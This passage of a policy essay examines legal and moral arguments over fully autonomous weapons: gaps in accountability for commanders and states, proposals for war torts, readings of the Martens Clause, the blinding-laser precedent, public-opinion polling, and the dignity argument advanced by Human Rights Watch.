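The number of hard cases depends on how the law treats people who knowingly take a risk. In its chapter on criminal law, Human Rights Watch accepts that commanders could be liable if they intended a crime or at least knew of the robot's criminal act. It discusses reckless use only as a ground for a civil suit. Crootof would also allow prosecution of a commander who recklessly deployed a weapon in a city when it could not distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. She relies partly on a Red Cross commentary that describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

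Suppose a commander sends a weapon into farmland after seeing tests in which it occasionally fired on farmers. He could be a war criminal under Crootof's standard, but on Human Rights Watch's reading he would probably escape liability. The default rule in the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, is closer to Human Rights Watch's position. It requires that the accused either mean to cause the harm or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which is hard to say of an occasional failure. The accountability gap is therefore wider in some courts than in others. Ignorance might not protect the commander, since Moritz College of Law (2024) suggests that deploying such a weapon without fully understanding whether it will behave predictably and lawfully could itself breach international law.

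States could go further and criminalise negligence, which means failing to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The law professor Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Crootof discusses, would hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for its foreseeable failures. Crootof opposes this, arguing that fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and that prosecutions would either look political or never happen. She also expects that an offence limited to autonomous weapons would eventually spread to all weapons. Yet she notes that the laws of Azerbaijan and the Netherlands already cover negligent war crimes, so the idea is not obviously unworkable.

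### Making the state pay

Human Rights Watch concedes that the law could "relatively easily" assign responsibility to the state using the weapon. Two recent papers on autonomous cyber operations, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), explain that this is because international law treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. The state would therefore be responsible for the village massacre even if no individual was guilty.

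Enforcement is harder. *Mind the Gap* cites a 2012 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found states immune from civil suits even over serious violations of international law. The villagers would probably need their own government to take up the claim.

Crootof proposes building on state responsibility with a category of "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which the state must answer. A tort is a civil wrong, and she points out that modern tort law grew out of the machine accidents of the Industrial Revolution. She argues for strict liability, under which the state would pay whether or not anyone had been careless. States have the money to compensate victims, and they choose which weapons to develop and buy. The same act could be both a war tort and a war crime, so officers who acted recklessly would still face trial.

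Crootof thinks states may resist moral blame more than paying. The United States offered to compensate the families of those killed on Flight 655 soon after shooting it down, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case, but it never admitted fault. A legal category that separated a state's fault from criminal guilt might make it easier for states to admit fault.

Human Rights Watch argued in December 2016 that compensation alone does not establish moral blame or recognise victims as people who were wronged. This objection applies only partly to war torts, because a finding against the state would declare that it had broken the law. The families would have that acknowledgement, though no individual would go to prison.

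Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, legal scholars who oppose a ban, reject the premise that someone must always be punishable. Crootof summarises their view as being that individual accountability is not worth giving up the benefits the weapons might bring. Human Rights Watch replies that accountability is a legal obligation and deters future violations. In the hard case, however, nobody chose to do wrong, so only carelessness is left to deter, and holding the state liable could address that.

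### What new law could close

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the CCW have agreed that humans must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that the weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. This rules out blaming the machine but does not settle who in the chain should answer for a killing. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed in 2022 that the policy debate had paid little attention to how states would hold people responsible in practice.

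The instrument that experts are to draft by 2028 could provide some accountability by making reckless deployment a crime, requiring a named commander for each mission, and obliging armies to withdraw a model after an unexplained killing. Records would also matter because, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out, the delay between authorisation and attack lets commanders deny knowing what the weapon did. The paper also notes that a state could keep complete records and never show them to its legislature or the public.

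Such rules would still not cover the rare case in which a well-tested weapon fails after careful people deploy it. *Warfare* (2026) also finds the gap argument most effective for unpredictable acts, where blaming the person who chose the weapon may seem unfair. Requiring meaningful human control would not fully remove the problem either. Crootof notes that an operator could make an informed decision about a well-tested weapon and it could still commit a serious violation.

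This remainder is inherent in autonomy, at least for weapons whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. It can be small, because a commander who ignores evidence that a weapon often kills civilians is reckless. But a complex system can keep failing in new ways, each of which its users can plausibly call unforeseeable. The failures could also be terrible. A machine could kill everyone in a village by accident, and there might be nobody to prosecute, whereas there almost always is when soldiers do it.

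Governments may not accept the new liability. Crootof cites research on more than a dozen treaties that would make polluters pay for environmental damage across borders, few of which have entered into force. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions did enter into force, so Human Rights Watch may be right that a ban is the more realistic aim, even though it would require states to give up the weapons.

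## How the Martens Clause brings compassion into the law

In its case for a ban, Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens Clause legally obliges states to weigh moral objections to new weapons. The clause's modern wording dates from Additional Protocol I of 1977. Under it, civilians and combatants in cases "not covered" by the protocol or by other treaties keep the protection of principles of international law that come from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". None of these phrases mentions compassion, so Human Rights Watch has to show that at least one of them requires it.

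### A compromise over occupied territory

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the original clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over military occupation, not weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call*, the great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies, but the lesser powers thought the proposed rules would protect civilians too little. Under the clause, people who resisted an occupier could still claim some protection even if the treaty did not mention them.

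Later negotiators used the clause more widely. The 1949 Geneva Conventions include it in their articles on withdrawal, so that a state leaving a convention remains under some restraint. The 1977 protocol moved it to the general principles, and according to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, it should apply however technology develops. Most weapons treaties since 1925, including the CCW, also refer to it in their preambles, although a preamble creates no binding rules. The International Court of Justice has called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology".

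### From a safeguard to a requirement

In 2012 Human Rights Watch treated compassion and the Martens Clause separately. *Losing Humanity* discussed machines' lack of emotion in a chapter on "other threats" to civilians, after the legal analysis. Its short section on the clause quoted the principles of humanity but discussed only public conscience. In 2014 Human Rights Watch wrote in *Shaking the Foundations* that human rights law "does not require the exercise of compassion in particular", though compassion could help police officers comply with it.

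*Heed the Call* brings compassion inside the law. Its argument starts from the premise that existing treaties cover fully autonomous weapons only in general terms, so the Martens Clause applies. The clause doesn't define the principles of humanity, but Human Rights Watch and IHRC derive two duties from the legal literature:

- Humane treatment. An actor needs compassion as the motive for limiting harm, and legal and ethical judgement as the means of working out how. A robot has never suffered, so it cannot feel for someone who does. For judgement, the report relies on the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who reviewed attempts to program ethics into robots and found that they worked only in constrained settings.
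- Respect for life and dignity. Respecting life means killing as little as possible, which again requires judgement and, the report adds, the disputed human resistance to killing. Respecting dignity means that whoever kills must understand what a life is worth and what its loss means.

The dictates of public conscience are a separate test, which the report applies by looking at polls and at what experts and governments say.

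The weakest step in the argument is from humane treatment to compassion. The law on humane treatment mainly concerns what people do. A guard who feeds and shelters his prisoners only because he fears a court martial is still treating them humanely. Human Rights Watch takes its definition of compassion, a "stirring of the soul", from the fundamental principles of the Red Cross, which guide a relief movement rather than soldiers. It also quotes a maxim that capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, and wounding him better than killing him, but a machine could follow that ranking without feeling anything. Compassion makes humane conduct more likely, but that doesn't mean the law requires it.

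The claim about judgement is stronger, because limiting a harm requires recognising it. But it depends on what machines can do, and Sharkey's findings are about robots from 2018 or earlier.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who interpret the main treaty on civil and political rights, has since used similar language. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the committee's 2019 comment on the right to life. The committee wrote that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, and that states should not develop them unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. This gives compassion some legal standing, but the exception implies that a weapon without compassion could still be lawful.

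### Three readings of the clause

Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law, the unwritten rules states follow out of a sense of obligation, still binds them when no treaty covers the matter. The argument from compassion then has no legal force unless custom already forbids letting machines decide to kill. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes the clause's references to humanity and public conscience redundant, whereas lawyers normally assume that every term in a treaty has a meaning.

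At a CCW meeting in 2015, the United States took a position close to the narrow reading. It denied that the clause by itself outlaws any specific weapon, let alone one that nobody had built yet. But it accepted that humanity and public conscience were relevant to discussing the ethics of automation in war.

The widest reading of the Martens Clause treats humanity and public conscience as independent legal tests, so a weapon that fails either is unlawful even without a new treaty. Human Rights Watch's claim that autonomous weapons would violate the clause depends on something like this reading. But this reading, combined with the organization's account of dignity, would prohibit too much. A landmine has no understanding of the person who steps on it, so landmines would have been illegal long before campaigners won the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which refers to the clause in its preamble.

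The jurist Antonio Cassese proposed a middle reading, in which courts should interpret doubtful rules in line with humanity and public conscience. This could help the campaign with proportionality, because if it is unclear whether a computer's estimate can replace the judgement of a reasonable commander, the clause would support requiring a person to judge. It would help less in the case of a child who points a gun at a soldier, because Human Rights Watch itself accepts that shooting him might be lawful. On Cassese's reading, the clause has little effect where the law clearly permits a killing, which is where compassion adds most to the law.

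Human Rights Watch argues that, however the Martens Clause is read, states must at least consider humanity and public conscience when they assess new weapons. In 2018 the Red Cross likewise left open whether the clause is a binding standard or an ethical guideline, but observed that such concerns had led states to negotiate weapons treaties. This is enough to support a call for a new treaty, but it doesn't mean autonomous weapons are already illegal.

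### Is there a gap to fill?

Michael Schmitt, who also disputes the accountability gap, raised an earlier objection in his 2013 reply to *Losing Humanity*. The clause is written to apply only where treaties do not cover a matter, and he argued that many treaty rules already govern new weapons. In his view, those rules prohibit an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants, and the clause has no gap to fill when a weapon complies with them.

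Human Rights Watch answers that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined a robot that decides for itself when to use force. Neither side's test for a gap works well. If general rules are enough to cover a weapon, the clause would almost never apply, because distinction and proportionality govern all weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's remark about military technology. If only a specific treaty is enough, the clause applies to nearly every rifle and shell. A better question is whether the general rules depend on something that autonomy removes, such as a person making the decision. If they do, there is a gap, but it concerns human judgement more than compassion.

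### The ban on blinding lasers

Human Rights Watch relies on the precedent of the 1995 CCW protocol against blinding lasers. By its account, experts at meetings that the Red Cross convened from 1991 called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable", and the Red Cross lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck said that states should take particular account of the Martens Clause's criteria. The Red Cross also ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers whom poison gas had blinded in the First World War. At the CCW's review conference, UN agencies and campaigners called the lasers inhumane, and Chile hoped for preventive action so that states would not have to remedy the misery later.

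Some of the parallels are close. The ban came from the same convention and was pre-emptive, and critics of the weapons objected in moral terms. Pakistan cited the precedent in 2013 when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

But people objected to the lasers because of what they did to their victims, and being blinded for life is just as terrible when a person aims the laser. An autonomous weapon may fire ordinary bullets that cause ordinary wounds, and the campaign objects instead to how the decision to fire is made. Compassion also had a different role in 1995, when people felt it for the blinded soldiers and nobody objected that the lasers lacked it.

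Armies would also have more to lose by agreeing to ban autonomous weapons than they did by giving up blinding lasers, which were one narrow class of weapon. Autonomy could go into aircraft, ships, vehicles and guns. Human Rights Watch says that the impact of autonomous weapons would be "exponentially greater" and that this makes a ban more urgent.

It is also unclear how much the clause contributed to the ban. In Human Rights Watch's account, the closest match to its wording comes from a European Parliament resolution of December 1995, which urged states to ratify a protocol they had already adopted. Moral revulsion clearly helped bring about the ban, but states still wrote a new rule, which suggests they did not think the clause had settled the matter.

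### What the polls measure

The evidence on public conscience began with *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007), an online survey of robotics researchers, policymakers, military personnel and members of the public. The US Army funded the project, and Arkin opposes a ban. Respondents found a weapon less acceptable the less control humans had over it, and more than half rejected letting a robot take life by itself in open warfare or covert operations. Arkin cautioned that the sample made the results descriptive rather than quantitative.

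In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that 55 per cent opposed the "trend toward using" fully autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 per cent did. In a 2015 Open Roboethics Initiative survey of more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, 56 per cent opposed the weapons. Of all respondents, 34 per cent said their reason was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, which is closer to the campaign's moral claim than opposition alone.

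The largest series comes from the polling company Ipsos. In January 2017 it interviewed 11,500 people in 25 countries, and 56 per cent were opposed. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour among 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos conducted that poll for Human Rights Watch and the campaign. Human Rights Watch gives the full question. Respondents were told that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", and were then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. The question is fairly neutral, although mentioning a UN review hints that something may be wrong. Respondents weren't told whether the weapons would kill more or fewer civilians than soldiers do.

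The averages also hide large differences between countries. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* shows 60 per cent support in India in 2017 and 47 per cent in China, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. In Russia, 69 per cent were opposed, although their government later blocked treaty negotiations. The global average in Ipsos' later *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) is not adjusted for population. If the earlier averages were calculated the same way, India counted only as much as Belgium, and a majority in the average may not be a majority of the people in the countries polled.

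A newer survey suggests more tolerance, though its question was different. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,000 people each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The least popular use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, but its average rating was below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacking weapon would probably have rated lower.

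People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions rated the autonomous system lower, but the belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor of the ratings. Much of what looks like moral judgment of these weapons may therefore reflect how people feel about AI in general.

### Opinion and conscience

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, tested in 2016 how firm the opposition was. Without added context, 48 per cent of his American respondents opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. He gave other respondents scenarios in which the weapons would protect US troops or were more effective than the alternatives, and support rose. He concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the clause.

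In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had offered only favourable scenarios, none in which the robots malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She also distinguished conscience from opinion. More Americans will endorse torture if pollsters tell them it works, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it. Carpenter had earlier asked people to explain their views in their own words. Most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

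Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed to begin with. He argued that governments and campaigners will always frame the weapons in some way, so it matters how people respond. He thought anyone who claims to speak for humanity's conscience should meet a high standard of proof.

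Carpenter is right that the clause refers to conscience, and *Heed the Call* concedes that poll answers depend on the question and may not reflect moral thought. But her distinction doesn't settle what conscience requires. As she acknowledges, someone who would accept the weapons if they spared civilians also has a moral reason. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction is common, but that some people's attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks shifted people's answers in similar ways, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Better technology could remove the objection for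 people whose views depend on such risks, so their opposition is weak evidence that conscience forbids all killing by machines.

### Open letters and company pledges

Human Rights Watch gives more weight to experts, because they have usually thought about the question for longer. *Heed the Call* cites more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, more than 160 religious leaders and over 3,500 AI and robotics researchers who signed letters or declarations against the weapons. Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so the signatures cannot show how opinion divides. Some of the letters are mainly about other dangers. The researchers warned in 2015 of an arms race, and the heads of 116 technology companies warned in 2017 of hacking and of weapons in the hands of despots. These dangers are serious reasons for a treaty, but warnings about them are weaker evidence of public conscience, which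 the report defines as a sense of right and wrong.

Its evidence from industry has since weakened. After more than 3,000 employees protested against Google's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company pledged in June 2018 not to develop AI for use in weapons. In February 2025 it removed that pledge from its principles. If the pledge was evidence of public conscience, its removal should count as evidence too. Both decisions seem more likely to have mainly reflected pressure on one company, from its staff in 2018 and later from competitors and governments.

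Other companies still try to set limits. Jungherr and colleagues note that in 2026 the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic were in a public dispute over restrictions Anthropic wanted on military uses of its systems. The dispute shows that at least one leading developer was willing to resist a powerful customer, but it also shows why campaigners want a treaty. A company can drop its own rules or lose the contract to a competitor that has none.

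Governments' statements are also hard to turn into a legal verdict. *Heed the Call* treats wide agreement on human control as support for a ban on weapons without it, but governments can endorse human control and still disagree about how much they want. In 2015 Russia called the Martens Clause "an integral part of customary international law", so accepting the clause doesn't commit a state to the campaign's conclusion.

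### A machine that makes no mistakes

The dignity argument, which Human Rights Watch first developed in *Shaking the Foundations*, is that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss, so letting it decide to kill conflicts with the victim's dignity. This argument doesn't depend on opinion or on how well the weapons work. The report quotes Christof Heyns, the UN expert who had called for moratoria, as saying that if the weapons are morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence can justify deploying them.

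*A Hazard to Human Rights* applies this to policing as well as war, and accepts that even a system that made no errors would violate dignity. Human Rights Watch's reasons are that the machine cannot value human life, has no compassion, and reduces people to data points. It reduces them to data points because developers decide in advance what will count as a target, so nobody considers the individual's life when the weapon fires.

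In 2012, the argument for compassion was that a soldier who felt it might spare the child. Under the dignity argument, compassion matters even if the victim dies, because a killer who could feel it would at least have understood what he was doing.

A philosopher might object that human killers often fail this test too. By Human Rights Watch's definition, a killing undermines dignity if the killer takes no account of the victim's individual worth. A gunner who shells map coordinates takes no account of it, and neither does a soldier who shoots out of hatred. Human Rights Watch could reply that these people at least have the capacity to value a life, but that would imply that a soldier who kills with contempt respects his victim more than a machine that spares everyone it can, which is hard to believe. The 2025 report admits that soldiers and police sometimes violate rights "egregiously", but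 answers that people can and do uphold them every day. That is true, but it doesn't explain how a capacity the killer never used benefits the person he killed.

The reply is harder to reject if the machine saves lives. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in an operation and a machine would kill 10. A civilian who doesn't know whether she would be among the dead has good reason to prefer the machine, and an army that sent soldiers anyway would be accepting a greater risk to her life for the sake of her dignity. Heyns would still reject the machine. That position is coherent, since many people reject torture even when it might save lives, but its supporters have to accept the extra deaths.

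The dignity argument is more convincing as a criticism of the people who use the weapons. A commander who sends out a machine to kill anyone who fits a profile has arranged for people to be killed without anyone considering them individually. Landmines also kill people this way, and many states have banned them. A gun that shoots down missiles does not. The argument therefore supports the campaign's current demand, to prohibit systems that target people, more strongly than it supported the original call to ban every fully autonomous weapon.
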